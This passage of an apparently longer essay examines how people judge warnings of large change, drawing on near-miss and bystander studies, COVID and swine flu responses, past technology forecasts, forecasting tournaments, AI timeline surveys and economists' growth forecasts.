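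Surviving a storm can be good evidence that a house is safe. Suppose a house is equally likely to be sturdy, with a 5% chance of damage in each hurricane, or weak, with a 40% chance. The chance of damage in the first storm is 22.5%. If the house comes through unharmed, it is now more likely to be sturdy, and the chance of damage in the next storm falls to about 18.5%. But the second study gave people the probability of damage. Someone who knows that figure has almost no reason to revise it after one lucky escape, yet near misses still made people less willing to leave.

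In a 2012 paper, the same researchers found that the effect of a near miss depends on how people interpret it. People took more risks when they saw it as a disaster that did not happen, and more care when the description led them to see it as a disaster that almost happened.

Someone who has lived through several widely publicized AI predictions that didn't come true has to make the same distinction. Those failures are a stronger reason to doubt the next prediction if the technology didn't work than if it came later than promised but kept improving.

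### How the unusual becomes normal

Slow changes may never produce a moment that feels like a disaster or a narrow escape. In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception of climate change* (2019), Frances Moore and three colleagues measured how quickly people get used to strange weather. Using more than two billion Twitter posts from the continental United States, they counted how often people in each county mentioned the weather and compared this with how unusual each week's temperature was for that place and time of year.

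People remarked on unusual temperatures in their social media posts at first, but less and less as the same temperatures came back in later years. The researchers estimated that people's idea of normal weather depends on what they experienced between two and eight years earlier, or about five years on average. Extreme temperatures still made the language of people's posts more negative after they had stopped mentioning the weather, so they had probably not adapted to the heat in any useful way.

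Suppose a town warms by 0.03°C a year. A 35-year-old who has always lived there has seen it warm by about 1°C. But if people compare each year's weather with the weather five years before, they notice a change of only 0.15°C, however long the warming continues.

Economic change might feel similar. If annual growth rose by half a percentage point every year, it would go from 2% to 17% in thirty years, but someone comparing it with five years earlier would never see a rise of more than 2.5 points. This is only an analogy, since tweeting about the weather is very different from forming a view about the economy. It also fails for rapid change. If growth doubled every two years, it would always be more than five times the rate people remembered from five years earlier, a difference they could hardly miss.

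### Other people's calm

People also judge danger by watching each other. In *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had male Columbia University students fill in a questionnaire in a small waiting room. After a few minutes, smoke began to enter through a wall vent. The researchers watched for six minutes to see whether anyone would leave to report it.

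| Who was in the room | Outcome |
|---|---|
| One student alone | 18 of 24 students reported the smoke (75%) |
| One student with two actors who ignored the smoke | 1 of 10 students reported it (10%) |
| Three students, none of them actors | Someone reported it in 3 of 8 groups (38%) |

If the three students in a group had each acted as they would have alone, someone would have reported the smoke in about 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³). Students who stayed in the room told the researchers afterwards that they had decided it wasn't a fire. Some thought it was steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and two suggested "truth gas".

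Latané and Darley argued that each student tried to look calm while checking how the others were reacting, so everyone saw calm faces and concluded that nothing was wrong. Other people's behaviour is usually good evidence, but it is much weaker evidence when they are all relying on each other's. The 35-year-old whose colleagues all pay into their pensions learns little about 2060 from their behaviour if each of them does it because the others do.

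The experiment was small, particularly the group with the actors, and later work has qualified its findings. Peter Fischer and colleagues combined the results of many bystander experiments in 2011 and found that the presence of other people held someone back less when the emergency was clearly dangerous. Other people's calm seems to have the most influence when the signs are ambiguous, as they were with the smoke.

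### The fire-alarm debate

Yudkowsky applied the experiment to AI in his 2017 essay "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence". Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people can. He argued that a fire alarm is useful mainly because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody feels foolish for walking out. Smoke under a door may be better evidence of a fire, since most alarms are false, but it doesn't give people that shared knowledge. He did not expect any event to do this for AGI, because people could find a harmless explanation for each advance. He thought those who waited for general agreement before reacting would probably still be waiting when AGI arrived.

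Katja Grace, who founded the research project AI Impacts, replied in 2021 with "Beyond fire alarms: freeing the groupstruck". She agreed that groups can get stuck in this way but doubted that fire alarms work mainly by removing embarrassment. An alarm also gives people evidence and makes staying put unpleasant. She also thought a group could start to act without one decisive signal, as evidence built up and people discussed it.

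Events since then fit Grace's account fairly well on this point. In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and hundreds of researchers signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Expressing this concern in public became much less embarrassing, even though no single AI system had settled the question. Yudkowsky could fairly answer that signing a statement is much easier than changing plans.

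The smoke-filled room experiment can't support a conclusion about AI itself. The students could all see the smoke and were wrong only about what it meant, whereas people who disagree about AGI also disagree about how much evidence there is. The experiment is a reason to discount other people's calm, but it doesn't change how strong the evidence about AGI is.

### January to March 2020

In the first months of COVID-19, the trend was visible, but many people and institutions were slow to act on it. China closed off the city of Wuhan on 23 January 2020, and the World Health Organization declared an international emergency a week later. The main US stock index still closed at a record high on 19 February. Italy's reported cases doubled roughly every three days, from about 1,700 by 1 March to about 9,200 by 9 March, when its government announced a national lockdown. Racegoers made about 250,000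 visits to the Cheltenham Festival in England between 10 and 13 March, and Britain did not lock down until 23 March.

The UK's public inquiry into Covid-19 concluded in November 2025 that the response had been "too little, too late". It cited modelling suggesting that a lockdown one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England's first wave. That estimate depends on assumptions about how people would otherwise have behaved, but with infections doubling every few days, it is hard to dispute that an earlier lockdown would have reduced deaths.

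Several of the mechanisms above could have contributed. Few people in Britain had lived through a deadly epidemic, and the recent alarms over SARS and bird flu had barely affected them. Most people underestimate exponential growth. People could also see that everyone else was still going to work. Taiwan, which had suffered badly from SARS in 2003, began checking passengers arriving from Wuhan on 31 December 2019. This fits what Kates found in Aurora and Darlington, where people had prepared for the kind of flood they already knew. But British ministers also had too few tests to know how far the virus had spread, and some of their advisers feared that people would tire of restrictions imposed too early. Those are ordinary mistakes about a hard problem, and even a minister who fully expected a disaster could have made them.

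### Normalcy bias and the alarms that came to nothing

Writers on disasters often attribute such cases to "normalcy bias", a tendency to assume that life will go on as usual despite warnings. The term describes the behavior accurately enough, but it is close to circular as an explanation, because the only evidence that people had the bias is usually that they ignored the warning.

The term "normalcy bias" covers different problems that need different responses. A homeowner who has never heard of flood insurance needs information, while one who dismisses a 1% annual chance of flooding as too small may respond to the chance over thirty years. A student who ignores a sign of danger because two strangers nearby seem calm might react better alone. Telling any of these people to overcome normalcy bias would not help much.

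A more serious problem with the evidence is that people remember LaFollette, Agnes and COVID-19 because the disaster happened. Anyone who studies only disasters will find that people who carried on as normal were wrong, because the sample leaves out the cases in which they were right.

In early 1976 a young soldier at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, died of a strain of swine flu that scientists linked to the pandemic of 1918. Tests suggested that about 230 soldiers had caught it. *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), a study by Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg for the US health department, describes what happened next. In March President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country, and more than 40 million people were vaccinated that autumn. The virus never spread beyond the base. The vaccine, however, raised the risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare disorder that can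 cause paralysis, and the government stopped the programme in December. Later studies put the increase at about one case per 100,000 people vaccinated, or some 400 cases in all.

The officials who responded to swine flu in 1976 were, if anything, too influenced by the 1918 pandemic, which had shown them how bad influenza could be. They did not show normalcy bias. The people who dismissed the news that spring turned out to be right, but they may have used exactly the same reasoning as those who wrongly dismissed the news from Wuhan in 2020.

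Including false alarms changes the question from whether people ignored a warning to whether they should have acted on warnings of that kind. Suppose a precaution costs $1 and prevents a loss of $20 if the danger is real, so that it is worth taking whenever the chance of danger is above 1 in 20. If 10 warnings in every 100 are real, acting on all of them costs $100 and ignoring them all loses $200, so acting is the better policy even though 90 of the alarms are false. If only 2 in 100 are real, acting still costs $100 but ignoring them loses $40, so ignoring them is better. People following the better policy will therefore often look foolish in the first case and occasionally suffer a disaster in the second.

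The cost of a precaution matters as much as the odds that it will be needed. At a meeting in March 1976, Russell Alexander, a public-health professor who advised the US government on vaccines, asked whether the government could make a swine flu vaccine and store it until there were signs that the virus was spreading. If the virus never spread, this would have cost far less than vaccinating people immediately, but in an outbreak, distributing the vaccine might have taken too long.

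Engineers can estimate how often a flood warning is followed by high water, but nobody has a comparable figure for warnings that technology is about to radically change human life. The nearest substitute is the record of past forecasts about new technologies and what then happened.

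## Forecasts of technology compared with what happened

In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist turned futurist, and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by 2000.

### The list from 1967

Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked eight experts from industry and universities to rate past technology forecasts on a five-point scale. A 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, a 2 meant a good one that had come true, and a 3 meant "not yet". A 4 or 5 was for forecasts that were plainly wrong or baffling. About 45% of the forecasts had an average rating of 2 or lower, the threshold for counting as accurate.

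The panel gave some of its best ratings to the forecasts that businesses would use computers everywhere and that satellites would broadcast directly to homes. It gave some of its worst to the forecasts of human hibernation and of mining with nuclear explosives. Albright found that about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, but no more than half in any other field. He thinks long-range forecasts work best for technologies that keep getting cheaper, because lower costs let more people experiment with them, which keeps the trend going.

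The economist John Kay similarly concludes from the same list that someone who projected the pace of change in materials, transport, medicines and lifestyles forward from 1966 would have expected far more than happened. They would have expected too little only in electronics.

Kahn and Wiener were also much too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates on the list. Luke Muehlhauser (2016) notes in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* that they also gave a shorter list of "less likely" innovations, with odds that work out to between 17% and 83%. So even if they meant something weaker, they presumably put each of the main 100 above 83%.

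The Brier score shows what such confidence costs. For each forecast, take the probability given, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it didn't, and square the result. The score is the average of these squares, and lower is better. Someone who gave all 100 innovations a 90% chance, when 45 of them happened, would score:

0.45 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.55 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.45

Someone who gave a probability of 50% every time would score 0.25. The list may still have been informative, depending on how hard it was to pick 45 innovations that later happened. Muehlhauser points out that nobody asked other experts in 1967 about the same 100 innovations, so there is nothing to compare the result with.

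### Three science fiction writers

Famous forecasters may be famous because they happened to be right. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky explains that to avoid this problem, he asked the research firm Arb to score Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, who were famous for their stories. Arb searched about a third of their non-fiction and ignored their fiction.

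Arb's scorers marked each prediction as correct, incorrect or ambiguous. They also rated its difficulty from 1, for something people already generally knew, to 5, for a prescient claim with no trend to go on. Most predictions had no date, so Arb usually assumed that their time horizon was the average for the same author's dated predictions. The table covers predictions with a horizon of at least thirty years and leaves out the ambiguous ones.

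| Writer | All predictions correct | Technology only | Difficult (4 or 5) | Difficult, technology only, with a date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 of 52 (44%) | 11 of 15 (73%) | 10 of 21 (48%) | 5 of 6 |
| Clarke | 129 of 277 (47%) | 85 of 167 (51%) | 14 of 24 (58%) | 6 of 11 |
| Heinlein | 19 of 60 (32%) | 14 of 34 (41%) | 1 of 17 (6%) | 0 of 1 |

In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 people would read documents and books on telephone screens, and that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars. He also expected ground vehicles to float a foot or two above the road. Clarke wrote in 1949 that robot explorers would be scattered all over Mars by about 1983.

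Karnofsky calls this record "fine". He argues that today's AI forecasters have put in far more work than the three novelists did for their casual guesses, and that the new forecasts are good enough to take seriously even if they are no more accurate. This is a reasonable answer to someone who thinks long-range forecasting is hopeless, but it doesn't mean that a forecast of radical change has a 44% chance of coming true. Those percentages cover whatever the three men chose to write about, including fairly safe claims such as Heinlein's that nobody would have invented time travel.

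The three writers' combined hit rate also depends on how unclear cases are scored, falling from 44% to 37% if the 69 ambiguous predictions count as wrong. Heinlein predicted that a giant radar net run by an electronic brain would control all aircraft. Arb's scorers at first marked this correct, apparently because of autopilots, but changed it to ambiguous after a reader objected.

Scorers have disagreed much more about Kurzweil's predictions. His admirers say that 86% have come true. The programmer Dan Luu checked the list behind that claim and got 7%. Karnofsky cites two other assessments, both of predictions Kurzweil made in 1999. About as many of his predictions for 2009 were true as false, but among those for 2019, false ones outnumbered true ones by almost three to one.

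Luu blames Kurzweil's forecasting errors on his habit of expecting exponential growth almost everywhere. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year and would be rising by more than a year every year within ten years, so that people's expected remaining years would no longer shrink as they aged. American life expectancy was rising by only about 0.2 years a year. The economist Bryan Caplan was right every time in Luu's sample, mostly by making cautious predictions and betting against other people's bad ones, which shows that a forecaster can get a perfect score without predicting anything surprising.

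### Failures of nerve and of imagination

Clarke, who made mistaken forecasts himself, also studied how experts had wrongly dismissed new technologies. *Hazards of Prophecy* (Clarke, 1962) distinguishes two kinds of failure. In a failure of nerve, which he thought the more common, a forecaster has all the relevant facts but can't accept what they imply. In a failure of imagination, the forecaster reasons well from the known facts but doesn't allow for important ones that nobody has discovered yet.

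Arthur C. Clarke's best-known example of a failure of nerve is the astronomer Simon Newcomb, who declared that no combination of known materials, machines and forces could produce a practical flying machine. At about that time, the Wright brothers were fitting a petrol engine to a pair of wings. When Newcomb heard that they had flown, he conceded that flying machines might just be possible but thought they could never carry a passenger as well as a pilot.

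A calculation based on bad assumptions can seem to prove a prejudice. In 1941 another astronomer, J. W. Campbell, calculated that a rocket would have to weigh a million tons at take-off to carry one pound to the moon and back. Clarke put the true figure at roughly one ton. Campbell's mathematics was correct, but he assumed a wasteful route and a very slow acceleration.

Clarke used "failure of imagination" more loosely in a talk around 1970 about life in 2001. In Clarke's story, the chief engineer of the British Post Office said that Americans might need the telephone but Britain had plenty of messenger boys. The engineer could see what the device did but not how it would change business and social life. The 35-year-old may likewise accept that machines will do most human work by 2060 but be unable to figure out what a pension would then be for.

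Both failures Clarke describes are ways of expecting too little. All his examples are technologies that eventually worked, so the sceptics he cites were bound to be wrong. He concluded that people will achieve anything theoretically possible if they want it enough, however difficult it is. Forecasters who follow that rule will avoid Newcomb's mistake but may predict developments that don't happen, such as undersea colonies. People often don't want a new technology enough to pay for it, or don't want it at all. Kay's example is fully automated shops, which were technically feasible when he wrote but which few people wanted.

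In the same 1970 talk, Clarke predicted that homes would have a console with a screen, camera and keyboard, on which people could read any newspaper in the world. He was right about the device but wrong to expect it within ten years. He also said that machines of superhuman intelligence would probably exist by 2001, and that helpers bred from chimpanzees would end the shortage of servants. Listeners would have been misled either by dismissing the whole talk as absurd, since it anticipated the internet, or by believing all of it.

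### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Forecasters now usually state probabilities and deadlines, so scoring their forecasts takes much less interpretation. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute tested forecasters in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 169 participants were either experts on particular dangers, such as AI or pandemics, or superforecasters, who have a measured record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, they worked through four stages, with rewards for accurate forecasts and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

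By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known, including four about AI. Three of these were about scores on standard tests: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (dozens of academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). The fourth was about when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The percentages below are the probabilities each group had given to the actual outcomes, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

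| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four outcomes were closer to one big surprise than to four separate ones, because improvements in the same kind of AI system lay behind all of them. If they had been independent, the chance of all four would have been about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' probabilities and about 1 in 500 by the experts'. The Olympiad result alone favours the experts' view over the superforecasters' by 8.6 to 2.3, a Bayes factor of about 3.7. This is only slightly stronger than the factor of 3 that MacAskill gave for a barely significant medical trial.

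Superforecasters and experts both overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed about 10,000 tonnes that year, while the median forecast was 320,000 tonnes among superforecasters and 600,000 among experts.

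These results don't fit the idea that forecasters simply expect too little change, because someone with that habit would have underestimated progress on hydrogen and carbon capture as well as on AI. But the superforecasters did expect less progress than the experts on all six of these questions, which made them more wrong about AI and less wrong about climate technology. Over all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

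The errors may differ because a company can raise a test score by training a better model, while cheap hydrogen requires factories, power supplies and customers who will sign long contracts. Forecasters may have overestimated how quickly physical technology would spread and underestimated how quickly software would improve. Six questions are too few to establish this, but the 1967 list shows a similar division between electronics and everything else. If the pattern holds, it matters for the 35-year-old, because machines that do most human work would need both better software and a great deal of new equipment.

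### Why expecting no change scores well

The tournament also provided some support for the continuity view. Individual forecasters failed to beat either a no-change forecast, which assumes that a quantity will keep its present value, or a simple formula that extended the current trend. Participants did much better than educated members of the public, but over these few years their skill gave them no advantage over these simple rules.

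The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. A no-change forecast is bound to do well on such questions. If an event has a true chance of 3%, a forecaster who says 3% can expect a Brier score of 0.0291, and one who says 0% can expect 0.0300. It would take far more than 38 questions to tell these two forecasters apart. The no-change forecast's good record is therefore almost no help in deciding whether an upheaval has a 0% or 3% chance of happening.

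Extending a trend is also different from expecting the world to stay the same. If AI's test scores are rising quickly, extending the trend predicts much higher scores next year. The same method gives a forecast close to the continuity view for the size of the economy, but close to the transformation view for a quantity that doubles every few months, so people who trust trends still have to choose which one to extend.

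The median of all the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's, roughly the difference between an average student and one who scores better than five-sixths of the class. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change forecast, but no evidence that it beat the trend forecast.

### Skill over three years and beliefs about 2100

The institute had hoped to use the accuracy of short-range forecasts to judge whose long-range forecasts to trust. The groups disagreed substantially about long-run dangers. The median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at about 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at about 0.4%. Months of argument, with rewards for persuading people, did little to narrow the gap.

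The short-range results don't show which long-run forecasts are right either. The institute divided participants into four groups by short-run accuracy and found no consistent difference in how dangerous they thought the century would be. For each long-run risk it examined, the correlation between participants' forecasts and their short-run accuracy was close to zero. The most accurate participants also held many different views of AI.

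This doesn't show that skill is useless for long-range questions. The most and least accurate of the tournament's main groups differed in accuracy by only 0.18 standard deviations, which leaves little difference in skill to correlate with anything. And 38 questions about the years up to 2025 may be a poor test of judgement about 2100.

More of the questions will be resolved in 2030, including whether Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he does say so, the result will favour the experts by a factor of 9, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 99/91, or about 1.09. Each uneventful year is therefore slight evidence for forecasters who expect little change, while one large surprise can be strong evidence against them. Anyone who judges forecasters only on ordinary years will overrate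 those who predicted that nothing would happen.

### The expert panel and its moving forecasts

Since June 2025 the institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys more than 300 experts, about 60 superforecasters and some 1,400 members of the public. Asking the same people repeatedly shows how their expectations change as evidence comes in.

In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published its panel's views on when AGI will arrive. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a system that companies can buy and that outperforms nine out of ten human professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming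 that this happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

The word "assuming" makes a large difference. Experts put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 50% only for the cases in which it arrives this century, so the overall figure is closer to 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. Their answers also give 75% by 2065 on the same assumption. If the probability rises steadily between those dates, the overall chance of AGI by 2060 is about 53%. (Multiplying medians gives only a rough answer, because the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the other.)

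The experts' 53% is higher than the 30% credence that the 35-year-old gives to machines doing most human work by 2060, but someone could reasonably accept both figures because they are for different claims. AGI as the panel defines it could exist for years before employers reorganised around it, and it need not be able to do physical work such as repairing a roof.

The panel has come to expect more from AI. Its members rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on political forecaster Nate Silver's scale, where credit cards are a level 7 and electricity a level 8. Among people who answered both times, the average superforecaster's rating rose from 7.50 to 7.89 in nine months, and the average expert's from 7.86 to 8.06. The shifts were modest, and three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their first answer.

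Some of the panel's shorter-term forecasts have already proved too low. The research group METR measures AI by the length of the software tasks it can complete, based on how long they take a human expert. In the survey of April and May 2026, participants predicted the longest task that any AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The record when the survey began was an hour and a half. The public's median forecast was 3 hours, and the medians for experts and superforecasters were about three and a half. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This exceeded the public's median forecast with more than seven months of the year left, and was only about 20 minutes below the medians for experts and superforecasters.

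The panel's median forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of hard programming problems, was also too low. A median can be far off even when many of the individual forecasts are not, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters had predicted at least 60% accuracy by 2030. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) estimates that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts comes from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty.

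Their report originally misstated one of its survey results. The question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030 and asked what percentage of the panel would eventually choose each as the best match for reality. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%. The institute first presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, but critics pointed out that a predicted share of votes isn't a probability. An expert who is certain that progress will be moderate, and so gives rapid progress no chance, should still answer 20% if they expect a fifth of their colleagues to call it rapid. The institute corrected the wording.

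Critics also objected to the scenarios. Even the slowest option included AI that could do about half of all eight-hour freelance programming jobs, though some panellists thought AI had already reached that scenario. An expert could therefore choose "slow" while expecting substantial progress, so the answers are a poor measure of support for the continuity view.

### Dates that moved later

Some recent evidence has not favoured people who expect faster change. On Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, one question asks when the first general AI system will appear. To qualify, a system must, among other things, pass a long conversation test and assemble a complicated model car. In 2020 the median forecast was about fifty years away. 80,000 Hours reported that by December 2024 it had moved up to 2031. In July 2026, Metaculus's list of questions showed a forecast of October 2032,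 so general AI was still expected to be a little over six years away, as it had been in December 2024.

A single shift to a later date is weak evidence against a forecast, since sensible forecasters sometimes have to make one. This shift was also tiny compared with the four decades by which the forecast had moved earlier since 2020. Repeated delays are a reason for suspicion, and people who remember Kurzweil's forecasts will recognise the pattern. Metaculus's date is much earlier than the panel's 2050, but the two questions differ, because the panel's AGI has to outperform skilled professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

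In April 2025 the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, including Scott Alexander, published *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and progress then accelerates sharply. They made many predictions specific enough to check. When they graded those for 2025, they found that measurable quantities had advanced at roughly two-thirds of the scenario's pace. They deserve credit for publishing this result, which is evidence against treating the story as a timetable.

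*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) updates a set of AI forecasts, including when the leading AI company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. The expected dates are now slightly earlier, and the forecasters have somewhat more confidence in them.

Progress could be slower than in *AI 2027* and still be far from ordinary. The scenario covers the 33 months from its publication to the end of 2027. At two-thirds of that pace, the rate measured for 2025, the same events would take about 50 months and finish in the middle of 2029, when the 35-year-old would still have 27 years of mortgage payments left. Progress could slow much further before then, particularly where it depends on new factories and power stations, and the early part of a scenario is only a limited test of its dramatic ending. But a delay of a year and a half is too short to make the scenario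 compatible with an ordinary 2060.

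## What people say they expect and what they do with their money

About 39% of American adults expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, but only 5% of American workers expect it to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then. Both figures come from *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a research note from the AI company Anthropic. Among Anthropic's staff, 91% expected AI to be able to make such a discovery, and over half expected it to be able to do at least 80% of their work.

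The public's two answers are consistent, because a system could discover a drug without being able to run a nursery. People also know their own jobs better than they know prize-winning chemistry, so the 5% may be the better-informed answer. The two groups have also had different experiences of AI. Of the adults who use AI in their jobs, 26% report that it cuts the time they need for a task by at least three-quarters. Among the staff, 59% do. But in both groups, people who expect AI to do more of their own work also expect higher unemployment.

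### Two dates for nearly the same event

AI researchers have given answers that are much harder to reconcile. Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led four surveys of them, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 (AI Impacts, *FAQ*). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes the October 2023 survey, which 2,778 researchers answered. Some estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others estimated when "full automation of labor" would be feasible, meaning machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply.

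An occupation consists largely of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job, or come very close. Yet the researchers gave an even chance of machines doing every task by 2047 and every job by 2116. The latest wave of answers has the same inconsistency. AI Impacts collected those answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian financial news site.

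| Survey | Even chance that machines can do every task | Even chance that machines can do every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The 35-year-old hopes to retire around 2060, which is after the most recent date for tasks and well before the one for occupations. In AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Tom Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 answers and found that other writers had reported the date for tasks far more widely than the date for occupations.

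*AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* notes that the two questions went to different participants, so no individual researcher was necessarily inconsistent. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the question about tasks and 774 answered the one about occupations. But the survey assigned the questions at random, so groups this large should hold roughly the same opinions, and a 69-year difference is far too large to be due to chance.

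Small changes in wording can change these dates a lot. For the question about tasks, half the participants were given probabilities and asked for the years, and the other half were given years and asked for the probabilities. Both groups were describing the same event, but the first put an even chance of it 17 years away and the second put it 34 years away.

The two questions also differed in ways that may have affected the answers. Only the question about tasks told participants to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before estimating a date for all occupations, participants considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then had to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought of such a job will probably give a later date than someone who hasn't. Grace and colleagues mention differences between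 the questions as possible causes of the gap but say they do not know what explains it.

Some participants may have been thinking about when employers would actually replace people, even though the instructions for both questions said "Think feasibility, not adoption." *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes full automation as requiring "economic deployment" as well as capability, and if specialists read the milestone that way, busy survey participants may have too. It is also reasonable to think that a job is more than its tasks. A surgeon has to take responsibility for a patient, deal with relatives and decide which task to do next, and a person might not count any of these as a separate task.

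Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, was less charitable. In *AI Impacts Survey*, he asked whether the researchers expected machines to surpass people at everything and then sit idle for several generations. He suspected that they were choosing not to think too hard and assuming that life would carry on as normal. If he is right, this is a clear case of people accepting the transformation view but still forecasting with the continuity view. The gap alone doesn't show that he is right, because a wording effect would look the same. The gap has existed since the start. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) reports that the 2016 survey gave 45 years for tasks and 120 for occupations, even though the questions were worded to be logically equivalent.

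The dates also depend on the statistical method. The surveyors fitted a smooth curve to each person's three estimates and averaged the curves. In Adamczewski's table, this method doesn't give an 80% chance of automating every occupation until 2843, which surely reflects the shape of the curve more than anyone's opinion. He pooled the answers to both questions, used more flexible curves and took the median, which gave an even chance by 2073 and an 80% chance by 2103. The pooled dates are a compromise between two sets of answers and can't show which question people understood better.

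The sample also has limits. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts invited researchers at 19,874 email addresses to the latest wave and analysed 1,580 responses. People at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented because their employers now publish less.

### Economists who expect capable AI and ordinary growth

Economists show a similar pattern when they forecast growth, but they have also explained their reasoning. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked several groups what AI would be able to do by 2030 and how the American economy would then perform. A summary of the same study, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, lists 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public, who answered between mid-October 2025 and the end of February 2026. The AI experts were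 27 people from industry and 25 from policy, as Klement notes in *How fast is AI going to develop?*

Each participant assigned probabilities to three scenarios for 2030. With slow progress, AI is a useful assistant that can write a good literature review and do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. With moderate progress, it can do almost all of the programming jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere that people can. With rapid progress, AI is better than people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It does years of research in months or days, and robots can work in any home or factory. In every scenario, an ability counted only if the machine was as cheap and reliable as people are today.

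The average economist gave these scenarios probabilities of 39%, 47% and 14%, which implies a 61% chance that AI would make at least the moderate advance within about five years. Yet economists' median forecast for economic growth was 2.5% a year, the same as every other group's. That is higher than typical official and private forecasts of about 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run, but too low for people to notice a transformation.

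If progress were rapid, the median economist expected growth of 3.5% a year, and experts as a whole expected about 4%. The economists also expected the share of adults who work or look for work to fall from about 62% to 55% by 2050, with AI causing roughly half of the fall, or about 10 million lost jobs. The richest tenth of households would own 80% of the country's wealth, a share last seen in 1939. These would be large changes, but each has some precedent in the last hundred years.

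Are the economists' answers consistent with each other? If growth is 3.5% in the 14% of cases with rapid progress, it has to average about 2.3% in the rest to give 2.5% overall:

0.14 × 3.5 + 0.86 × 2.3 ≈ 2.5

This check is rough because it mixes averages and medians, but it reveals no contradiction. Klement reports that participants expected slow progress to add essentially nothing to growth and moderate progress to add only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points. The economists can therefore expect both much better AI and ordinary growth, as long as they are right that even very capable AI does little for growth.

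Karger and colleagues studied why experts disagree about the long-run economy, using a variance decomposition, which divides the spread in forecasts among its possible sources. They found that the disagreement came mainly from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less from different beliefs about how fast AI would improve. The economist Tom Cunningham had argued the opposite in 2025.

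Suppose, for example, that two economists agree that rapid progress would add 1.5 percentage points to growth, but one gives it a 14% chance and the other 30%. Their growth forecasts differ by only 0.24 points. If both instead give it a 14% chance, but one expects it to add 1.5 points and the other 12, their forecasts differ by almost 1.5 points. More evidence about AI's test scores would do little to settle this second disagreement.

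### A model with growth of 15%

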